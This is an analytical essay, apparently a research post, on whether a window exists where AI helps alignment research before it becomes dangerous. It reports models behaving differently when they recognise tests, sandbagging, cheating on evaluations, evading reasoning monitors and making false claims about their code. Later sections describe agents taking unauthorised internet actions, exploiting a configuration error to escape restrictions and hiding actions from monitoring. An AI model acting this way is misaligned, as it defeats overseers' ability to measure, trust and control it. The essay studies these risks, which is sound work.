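A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell the difference. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, measured this in 2025 during part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included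 no alignment exercises. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but more general reasoning about graders and monitors increased on both kinds of test.

Awareness of being tested also affected what the model did. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who works at Apollo, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts. Hobbhahn also asks how far anyone can trust the remaining 80% of transcripts, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

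The newest figures are much higher. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI researchers compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. Depending on the model, they voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

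They also behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often guessed the test's purpose wrong. Those that worked out that they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should resist malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched real cases, but the result means that we can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always look safer in a test than they are.

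In other cases the models do look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% without it. The line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (53% compared with 57%). The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

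Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. By that method, awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't estimate how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

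Most of this evidence is about what models tend to do, whereas the window depends on what they can do. A model that knows it is being tested can distort measurements of its ability by doing badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score. In the second Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call behaviour that undermines people's control, including test awareness, a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe one artificial scenario in which a good score would block the model's release, and the finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples.

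Testers have ways to check whether a model's scores reflect its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming strategically, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the scores. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while models write down what they are thinking. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

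For the same reason, good behaviour is becoming harder to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figure may mean that OpenAI's training has worked. But METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour in June somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. When peralice looked closely at Fable 5.2's apparently honest transcripts, some contained false claims about what its code did.

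### The "cannot rule out" standard

Developers can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so they increasingly use a "cannot rule out" standard, applying the safeguards for a threshold unless they can show that the model is below it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent and, at first, with Astra.

If safeguards cost *C*, and leaving a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of *L*, a developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds *C*/*L*. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, that means any chance above 2%.

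This moves the declared upper edge down. Suppose an attack needs planning at level 6 and Heron's testers can be wrong by a point either way. They can't rule out danger once the measured level reaches 5, which is also where alignment experiments begin. The real window is one point wide, but the declared window has no width. The developer can still use Heron with safeguards. But as tests saturate, the standard will apply to every new model, and declaring a threshold crossed will no longer distinguish a model just below the edge from one far above it.

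Companies don't apply the "cannot rule out" standard to every danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold for faster AI research, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zvi argues that METR's estimate of a near-doubling meant no one could confidently say the model wasn't speeding up research that much. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, that uncertainty would have put the model over the threshold. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but he complains that the company doesn't say what score would have changed its decision.

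### Who measures usefulness

Usefulness should be easier to establish, because a lower bound on ability is enough. If an AI has done a good piece of alignment research, it can do such research, and nobody has to prove what it can't do. But most measurements of usefulness come from developers, who choose what to count and gain customers from a good result.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access for outside groups like METR depends on company policy. Companies can also limit what these groups publish, as when Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's November report.

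A few independent measurements exist. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot involved only one task, which had a clear score, and did not compare either model with working without AI.

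Models look weaker in independent tests of work without a clear score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, although newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" in a year.

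Caution moves the declared upper edge of the window down, and company estimates based on staff enthusiasm or easily scored tasks probably move the lower edge down too. Comparing one company's list of dangers with its list of achievements might therefore get the width of the window about right while placing both edges too early.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured ability and the level at which it becomes dangerous, to allow for measurement error. The first Singapore Consensus, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), notes that better quantitative methods would reduce the need for large margins, but doesn't specify how large the margins have to be.

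Time horizons allow a rough calculation, though they don't measure danger directly. Suppose a model becomes useful for supervised research at a horizon of 16 hours and dangerous at 160, so the window spans a factor of ten. The developer has to stop early enough that the true horizon can't already be 160 hours. It can check usefulness by looking at the model's work, so it needs a safety margin only below the 160-hour threshold.

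| What the margin allows for | Size of margin | Stop at a measured horizon of | What remains of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 160 hours | A factor of 10 |
| Error in the human times | 2.3 | 70 hours | A factor of 4.3 |
| The same error, and four months between tests | 4.6 | 35 hours | A factor of 2.2 |
| The spread in METR's figures for Sol | 24 | 7 hours | Nothing |

The third row assumes that horizons double every four months, so a model tested today may have a successor twice as capable by the next test. At that pace, the margin in the last row amounts to about 18 months of progress. That margin may be too pessimistic, because nobody thinks that every successful cheat was as good as a solution. But the calculation leaves out deliberate underperformance, which a margin can't cover because nobody can estimate how much ability a model might conceal.

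Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, and that agents do worse on messy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that time horizons based on benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If models are that much weaker in practice, a developer might think it needs no safety margin.

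Benchmarks exaggerate ability most where real work is hard to score, as in alignment research. They probably exaggerate it less for some dangers, such as hacking, because a break-in either succeeds or fails, much like a benchmark task. If so, correcting for the exaggeration would raise the window's lower edge, where models become useful, more than its upper edge, where they become dangerous, and so narrow the window.

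Models became able to do supervised alignment research and to attack a weakly defended network in the same month, so any margin is larger than the window between those two abilities. The window before disempowerment may be wide enough for a margin of two or even five. But no existing test measures ability near the upper edge of that window, so a developer can't yet calculate how much of it a margin would use up.

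## Where do published estimates put the two edges?

Nobody can yet test whether an AI could disempower humanity, or reliably score research that is hard to check, so estimates of where the window begins or ends are either arguments from general principles or guesses from experience. Some writers describe both edges in words, and others put a number on one of them.

### Estimates in words

Yudkowsky sees no usable window for stopping other developers from building a catastrophic AI, because he thinks any AI able to stop them could also kill everyone. Christiano expects a wide window for alignment research, with AI giving some help well before it can double the pace of AI research, and great help by then. But he thinks danger could come before any AI can overpower people with molecular machines. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects other AIs to have either transformed research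 or killed people in "more boring ways" by that point.

We can check part of Christiano's prediction using METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace. The first half has held up, since Anthropic's agents did useful alignment research in April. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because agents still failed at open-ended research in August.

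Rogero quotes a colleague who doesn't know whether an AI could be capable enough to solve alignment but not to defeat humanity or design a successor that could. If that level of capability exists, the colleague thinks it is a small target that nobody could safely hit with current tools. Part of the disagreement with Christiano comes from how they define the window. Christiano's opens when AI starts to help and closes when AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, while the colleague's opens only when AI can solve the whole alignment problem and closes as soon as AI can design a dangerous successor.

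Greenblatt expects a lot of useful work from AIs too weak to rebel. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once time horizons reach about a month.

The view that there is no window has an odd consequence if abilities rise gradually. If the first AI that helps enough is already far more capable than it needs to be to cause a catastrophe, somewhat weaker AIs must have been dangerous before it without helping enough. Someone who expects capability to jump, as Yudkowsky tends to, can avoid this conclusion.

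### What METR considered too weak to be dangerous

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and asked whether its successors over the next six months could be dangerous. It looked for two abilities that it considers precursors to an AI takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causing a rapid explosion in AI capability. The other was "rogue replication", which means getting and keeping money and computers, and avoiding shutdown, without human help.

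The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It sampled growth rates from past data, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model internally for 60 days, and took a value near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes. Since other reasonable methods might give more, METR used 20 hours as its upper bound, and judged that even this was below the level needed for catastrophic risk through either precursor.

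METR gave examples of tasks that would still usually be too hard for a model at that level. One was writing a text adventure game to a specification, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed in all five attempts. METR also relied on real situations being messier than benchmarks, since a rogue AI would have to cope with police and fraud investigators trying to stop it.

METR argued that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would need almost fully automated engineering with very little checking. In at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time that writing it would have taken. People who check the code that carefully would therefore work less than ten times as fast, even if the AI wrote it instantly.

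So METR considered 20 hours safe, and danger could begin at 30 hours or at 3,000. METR also warned that AIs might contribute to a takeover without either precursor, for example by sabotaging work at an AI company, so 20 hours isn't a safe level for every kind of danger.

Models approached that level quickly. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, though this isn't directly comparable with METR's projection, which was for OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks. In June, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to show whether its horizon was above or below 20 hours.

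### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, defines an "automated coder" as an AI that could replace the whole coding staff at a company developing advanced AI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's horizons until they reach the level that the group guesses an automated coder would need. The group acknowledges that only some of the numbers in its model come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

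AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his guess for the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, put it at 125 years. In a comment on the update, Lifland explained that he sets a higher reliability bar for an automated coder than Kokotajlo does, and that the two count the length of large projects differently.

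How a task's length is counted can matter a lot. Suppose 50 programmers spend two and a half years on a piece of software. Counted as one task, that is 125 years of work. By the calendar, it is two and a half years, and if the programmers can divide it into separate pieces, an AI may never face a task longer than a month. Kokotajlo also argues that an automated coder only has to handle tasks long enough for its abilities to grow faster than the tasks it needs to do. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

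In the group's model, where horizons can grow faster and faster, the 125-fold difference moves the arrival of the automated coder by only 14 months. By August, AI Futures Project had concluded that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI that does tasks of every length as reliably as people do has an infinite horizon, and an automated coder might be such an AI.

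The group now gives most weight to another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess is that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, compared with about twofold in August 2026.

### Useful and dangerous in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of the contributors wrote, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. Early that year, the US government starts drawing AI companies closer, perhaps after seeing that AI could give a country a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare. AI passes the human level around the middle of the year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. In this scenario, AI becomes very useful for AI research and very dangerous in cyberspace within months.

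The scenario also includes something like this window between useful and dangerous AI. Its fictional Agent-3 has aims that differ from its developers', but it isn't plotting against them, and its copies make some effort to align the next model, Agent-4. They fail for much the same reasons as the human staff: they can't judge well enough whether they have succeeded, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety.

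In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 cooperates because of its aims, not because it is too weak to rebel, so the scenario doesn't quite describe a window. It is evidence of what informed forecasters found plausible in 2025, and it illustrates how a company could have helpful AI and still waste the opportunity.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists what each writer means by useful or dangerous. A dash means that the estimate doesn't address that side.

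| Who and when | Useful for | Dangerous because it can | Where the edge is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Stopping others from building a catastrophic AI | Kill everyone | Any AI that is useful enough is already dangerous | Argument |
| Christiano, 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Alignment research | Cause a catastrophe | Some help well before AI doubles the pace of AI research, and great help by then | Argument |
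| Rogero's colleague, quoted in 2025 | Solving alignment | Defeat humanity, or design a successor that can | A small target, if it exists | Argument |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Safety research | Take over | Much help before AI can replace all safety researchers, and danger by then | Argument |
| Greenblatt, 2025, at Redwood Research | Speeding up AI research substantially | – | Horizon of about one month | Judgement |
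| METR, November 2025 | – | Speed up AI researchers tenfold, or replicate without human help | Somewhere above a 50% horizon of 20 hours | Judgement, starting from measured horizons |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026, at AI Futures Project | Doing all of an AI company's coding | – | 80% horizon of one year (previously three) | Judgement |
| Lifland, April 2026, at AI Futures Project | Doing all of an AI company's coding | – | 80% horizon of 125 years | Judgement |
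| Kokotajlo, August 2026, at AI Futures Project | Doing all of an AI company's coding | – | Coding goes 20 times as fast | Judgement |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025, as told by Astral Codex Ten | Speeding up AI research substantially | Give a country a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare | Both in 2027 | Judgement, told as a story |

Four of these estimates address both edges for one purpose and one harm, and all four are based on argument. Only Christiano quantifies an edge, and only the one for usefulness. *AI 2027* covers both a purpose and a harm, but it gives dates rather than levels of ability. The estimates with horizons or speed-ups each cover one edge.

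None of the estimates in the table is based on a measurement of either edge. METR measured how long a task one model could do, but its view that 20 hours is too little comes from experience with earlier systems. Developers' thresholds, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling of AI progress, are choices about when to act and don't measure where danger starts.

Expert surveys mostly help estimate when human-level AI will arrive, which doesn't show when AI will start to help with alignment or when it could take over. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project discusses, produced a median date of either 2047 or 2116, depending on how human-level AI was defined. The 69-year gap also suggests that forecasters would need a very exact description of each purpose and harm before their estimates of the two edges meant much.

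### One scale in working hours

METR's figure and the AI Futures Project's requirement both use time horizons, so they can be put on one scale with two conversions. METR expected 50% horizons to be about four times as long as 80% horizons, though for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the ratio was closer to five. A year here means a working year of about 2,100 hours, which fits the settings in Lifland's model run if they store the requirement as the base-10 logarithm of minutes. The table treats Greenblatt's month as a 50% horizon of one working month.

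| Estimate | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as measured | 2.7 hours | 0.5 hours |
| METR: still too weak for catastrophe | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Greenblatt: AI research might speed up substantially | 175 hours | 44 hours |
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | 8,400 hours | 2,100 hours |
| Kokotajlo's earlier figure | 25,200 hours | 6,300 hours |
| Lifland: automated coder | 1,050,000 hours | 262,500 hours |

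METR's level is 420 times lower than Kokotajlo's requirement. If AI became dangerous at a horizon just above 20 hours and useful only when it could replace programmers, the horizon would have to double almost nine times after AI became dangerous before it became useful. The window would then be inverted, with the upper edge (danger) far below the lower edge (usefulness).

The most basic reason to doubt this reading is that METR named a level it considered safe, so its report does not put the start of danger below 8,400 hours.

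METR's danger and Kokotajlo's milestone may also be nearly the same event. METR thinks a tenfold speed-up would need almost fully automated engineering, and Kokotajlo's milestone, the automated coder, is an AI that has fully automated coding. If METR and Kokotajlo gave different horizons for that level of automation, they would be disagreeing about how to translate an ability into hours, so the difference wouldn't show whether the danger or the milestone comes first.

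Replacing every programmer is also a very demanding standard of usefulness. AI agents were already doing supervised alignment research in April 2026, when the longest horizon METR had reported was "at least" 16 hours. The lower edge for that work is near or below METR's 20 hours, so there is no sign of an inverted window for it on the same scale.

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task used to measure it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that 50% horizons were about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, and thought a ratio well over 100 was plausible. He had expected a ratio of about four. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so a ratio of 20 would give it about 240 hours on easily checked ones. That would put it above Greenblatt's one-month level, though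 it is far below that level on METR's tasks.

Forecasts that depend on horizons have the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model with eight parameters, criticises the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model for depending too heavily on horizons. In the AI Futures model, changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

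### The same estimates as speed-ups

Both groups also describe their levels as speed-ups, and measured this way, the order reverses. METR's danger level begins when AI researchers work more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo's automated coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast, but coding is only part of researchers' work. If it takes half of their time, a 20-fold speed-up in coding makes them about 1.9 times as fast overall (1/(0.5 + 0.5/20)). If they can shift their time toward work that benefits more, as in Kwa's simplest model, they become √20, or about 4.5, times as fast. Either way, a company could have an automated coder and still be well below METR's tenfold level.

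Estimates from METR and the AI Futures Project appear to put danger long before the automated coder when measured by horizon in hours, but after it when measured by speed-up. The speed-up comparison is probably better, because METR defined its level of concern directly as a tenfold speed-up, and the AI Futures Project considers an automated coder's speed-up much less uncertain than its horizon.

Speed-ups are still hard to measure. Kokotajlo's August estimate of twofold is a compromise between very different sources. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic staff gave answers that averaged four in an April survey. A speed-up of one means that AI doesn't help, so the group assumes that the excess over one grows exponentially. Going from 2 to 20 raises that excess from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. Starting from 4 takes fewer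 than three, and starting from 1.04 takes almost nine.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a speed-up multiplies the work of human programmers, so even a very large one doesn't show that AI could do the work without them. One of the update's three forecasters also thinks that the reliability of AI judgement, and how well AIs are aligned, may hold back the automated coder more than technical skill does. A company wouldn't replace its programmers with an AI it couldn't trust with the code, so if he is right, this kind of usefulness partly depends on solving alignment, which people hope AI will help with.

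Speed-ups also allow a rough comparison between Christiano's lower edge and METR's danger threshold. Christiano's factor of two is the pace of AI research as a whole, while METR's factor of ten is the speed of researchers, which raises that pace by less. Kwa estimates that a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up research about 1.8 times. If that relationship held as a power law for larger gains, a tenfold gain would speed up research about 3.7 times. AI would then start to help with alignment when research speeds up by a factor below two, and would reach METR's danger threshold near a factor of four, leaving a real but fairly narrow window. Christiano and METR each supplied only one edge, and neither has endorsed the other's.

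## How long would AI development stay inside the window?

A wide window could still pass quickly if AI improves fast enough. If the upper edge is *r* times the lower edge in time horizon, and horizons double every *D* months, development stays inside the window for

*T* = *D* × log₂(*r*)

months. Suppose AI becomes useful at a horizon of 20 hours and dangerous at 160, so that *r* is 8. Horizons then have to double three times to cross the window.

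Published doubling times for horizons differ by more than a factor of two. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, or about three months. At that rate, AI development would stay inside the window for nine months. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that horizons were doubling roughly every four months, which would mean 12 months inside the window. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean 21 months. The seven-month figure includes years of slower progress, so the shorter ones are probably better guides to the near future.

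Because the length of the stay depends on the logarithm of *r*, even a very wide window doesn't last long. With a four-month doubling time, the stay would be 24 months if *r* were 64, only twice as long as for *r* = 8. Safety margins also shorten the stay considerably. At the same pace, the window from 16 to 160 hours in the earlier example would last about 13 months, and a margin of 4.6 would reduce that to four and a half months. Nobody knows *r* for the window before disempowerment, so the formula can't yet forecast how long that window would last.

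### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time may shrink as AI speeds up research on its successors. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, three doublings take 4 × (1 + *q* + *q*²) months. That is 10.8 months if *q* is 0.9, 8.8 if *q* is 0.7 and 7 if *q* is 0.5.

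When *q* is below one, the total time also has a limit, *D*/(1 − *q*), however many doublings the window contains. If *q* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the limit is eight months. Development would still cross a window a thousand times as wide in time horizon within those eight months.

*q* is below one, and the feedback sustains itself, only when AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling needs twice as much research, that doubling takes a third longer than the last (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). The company can then keep up its pace only by adding people and chips.

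METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before shows that AI already speeds up research a good deal. The stay is probably longer than the roughly six months that dividing 12 months by 1.9 would give, because a four-month doubling time measured in 2026 already includes some of the acceleration. The estimate also doesn't show that *q* is below one, because one increase in speed doesn't show whether the next will be as large.

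According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei said at the end of November that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

### Four estimates in months and years

Several people have estimated how much time there will be, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have human-level general AI. This best case assumes that people have solved many other social problems. During that period, those actors could agree not to scale their systems up to the point where they destroy the world. The period starts when a lethal system is already within reach and ends when too many others can build one. His estimate is therefore of how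 long a few developers could restrain themselves, and most of that time would be spent at or beyond the window's upper edge.

Greenblatt finds it plausible that there will be more than half a year to a year in which AIs are at least very helpful for safety work, provided people can get good work out of them. This period starts near the window's lower edge, but he doesn't say that the AIs would be too weak to rebel throughout it, so some of it may fall outside the window.

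Greenblatt also thinks a short time could be enough. In his scenario, the AIs are well aligned and outperform the best human experts, and the company has about three million researcher-years of AI labour per year. If it devotes 20% of that labour to safety, two months provide 100,000 researcher-years, or ten years of work by 10,000 people. Greenblatt rounds this to about eight years. That would be a lot of research, but he assumes people can already trust the AIs with work they can't check. He also acknowledges that each AI researcher would have little computing power for experiments.

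According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, Amodei argued in September that slower progress could allow a year or two for alignment and testing. He was asking for this time in addition to whatever the window would otherwise provide, not forecasting how long the window would last.

Gan also uses an AI Futures Project estimate of 18 months between the automated coder and an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes development at full speed. The upper edge of the window probably falls within those 18 months, but nobody knows how far in.

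### What competition does to the time

If several developers are close together, each has a reason to hurry through the window. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that hurrying reduces the safety work people can do at each level of capability. If racing makes development twice as fast, people have only half as long to use a model at any given level before a more capable one replaces it.

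In the earlier example, 1,000 instances of Heron produced five researcher-years of sound alignment work in 120 days. In 60 days they would produce two and a half. If the company also cut alignment's share of the instances from 5% to 2% to keep up with a rival, the total would fall to one.

The loss is smaller if the AI that speeds up development also speeds up alignment research. If AI doubles the speed of both, people can do the same amount of alignment research in half the time. But the people who check the results don't become twice as fast, so the amount of work they can confirm may still fall by half.

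Some supporters of racing argue that slowing down wouldn't help alignment much, because researchers need strong models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously, but answer that the time available at each capability level still matters, and that some protections, such as laws and treaties, take time even with better AI. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if the developer won't stop after a bad result.

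Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice between racing and restraint with a table of payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, supporters of racing might give each a 2, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Even then, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the danger alone doesn't remove the incentive to race. Their case for restraint also depends on the claim that countries can influence each other's choices through agreements and deterrence.

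The size of a country's lead limits how long it can safely pause AI development. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any lead is secure, because AI companies can't yet prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A theft could cut a year-long pause short at any point.

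### Does a pause make catastrophe less likely?

More time inside the window is valuable only if people use it to reduce the danger. Gan's model makes this precise. It divides the danger into state hazard, the danger each month of having a model of a given capability, and step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

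where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is the capability gained per month and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both dangers. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the steps to the next milestone add 0.06 in total. A company that takes six months accumulates a hazard of 0.12, or an 11% chance of catastrophe. A company that takes 12 months accumulates 0.18, or 16%, because the steps are just as dangerous and it is exposed to the state hazard for longer. Going slowly is safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge. If that knowledge halves both hazards, the 12-month total falls to 0.09, or a chance of about 9%.

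The same reasoning shows when a pause is worthwhile. During a pause the company takes no steps, so the only danger is the one from the model it already has. A short pause reduces the total risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model.

Gan applies this to the 18 months after the automated coder arrives, assuming the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes 0.119 of future hazard, while waiting that month adds only 0.002. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. From month 15.9, even staying with the current model adds more danger than the extra research time removes, so that date resembles an upper edge of the window.

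A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Under the same conditions, starting the pause later does no better. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

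This partly supports Carlsmith's advice to use limited restraint inside the sweet spot, where AI can help. All of Gan's pauses happen after AI has automated coding, so even the earliest one would have strong AI help. Waiting for even better help gains little and could be disastrous if it goes on too long.

Gan also asks whether a developer could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a cap, close to 1% for each of three companies, and never to fall more than a year behind schedule. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap. The developer would have 30 months to lower it to the cap, which would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

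One plan works if the figure is at least 69%. Under this plan, the company spends a year working only on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, and it's hard to imagine a company accepting that unless it were forced to.

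The percentages are much less certain than the reasoning. Gan took most of the key inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and cites far lower estimates of the risk, such as 25% or 5–10%. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan chose a value for this that makes a particular year-long pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the benefit of pausing is partly an assumption of the model.

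If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing AI development increase the chance of catastrophe. Limiting the computing power for capability research enough to delay development by a year raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous.

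Even then, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 percentage points, because the company would have more chips when it resumed and would get through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes fast progress isn't dangerous in itself, and the reduction could disappear if it is.

### Have developers stopped when they saw danger?

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after models did things during training or testing that nobody had authorised. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then stopped some of its reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin,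 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

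Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and task authorisation. This is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model because of how it behaved.

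In November, however, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes as the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The newer model may well behave better than the one OpenAI shelved, but holding back GPT-6.1 Astra didn't keep the company at a lower level of capability for long.

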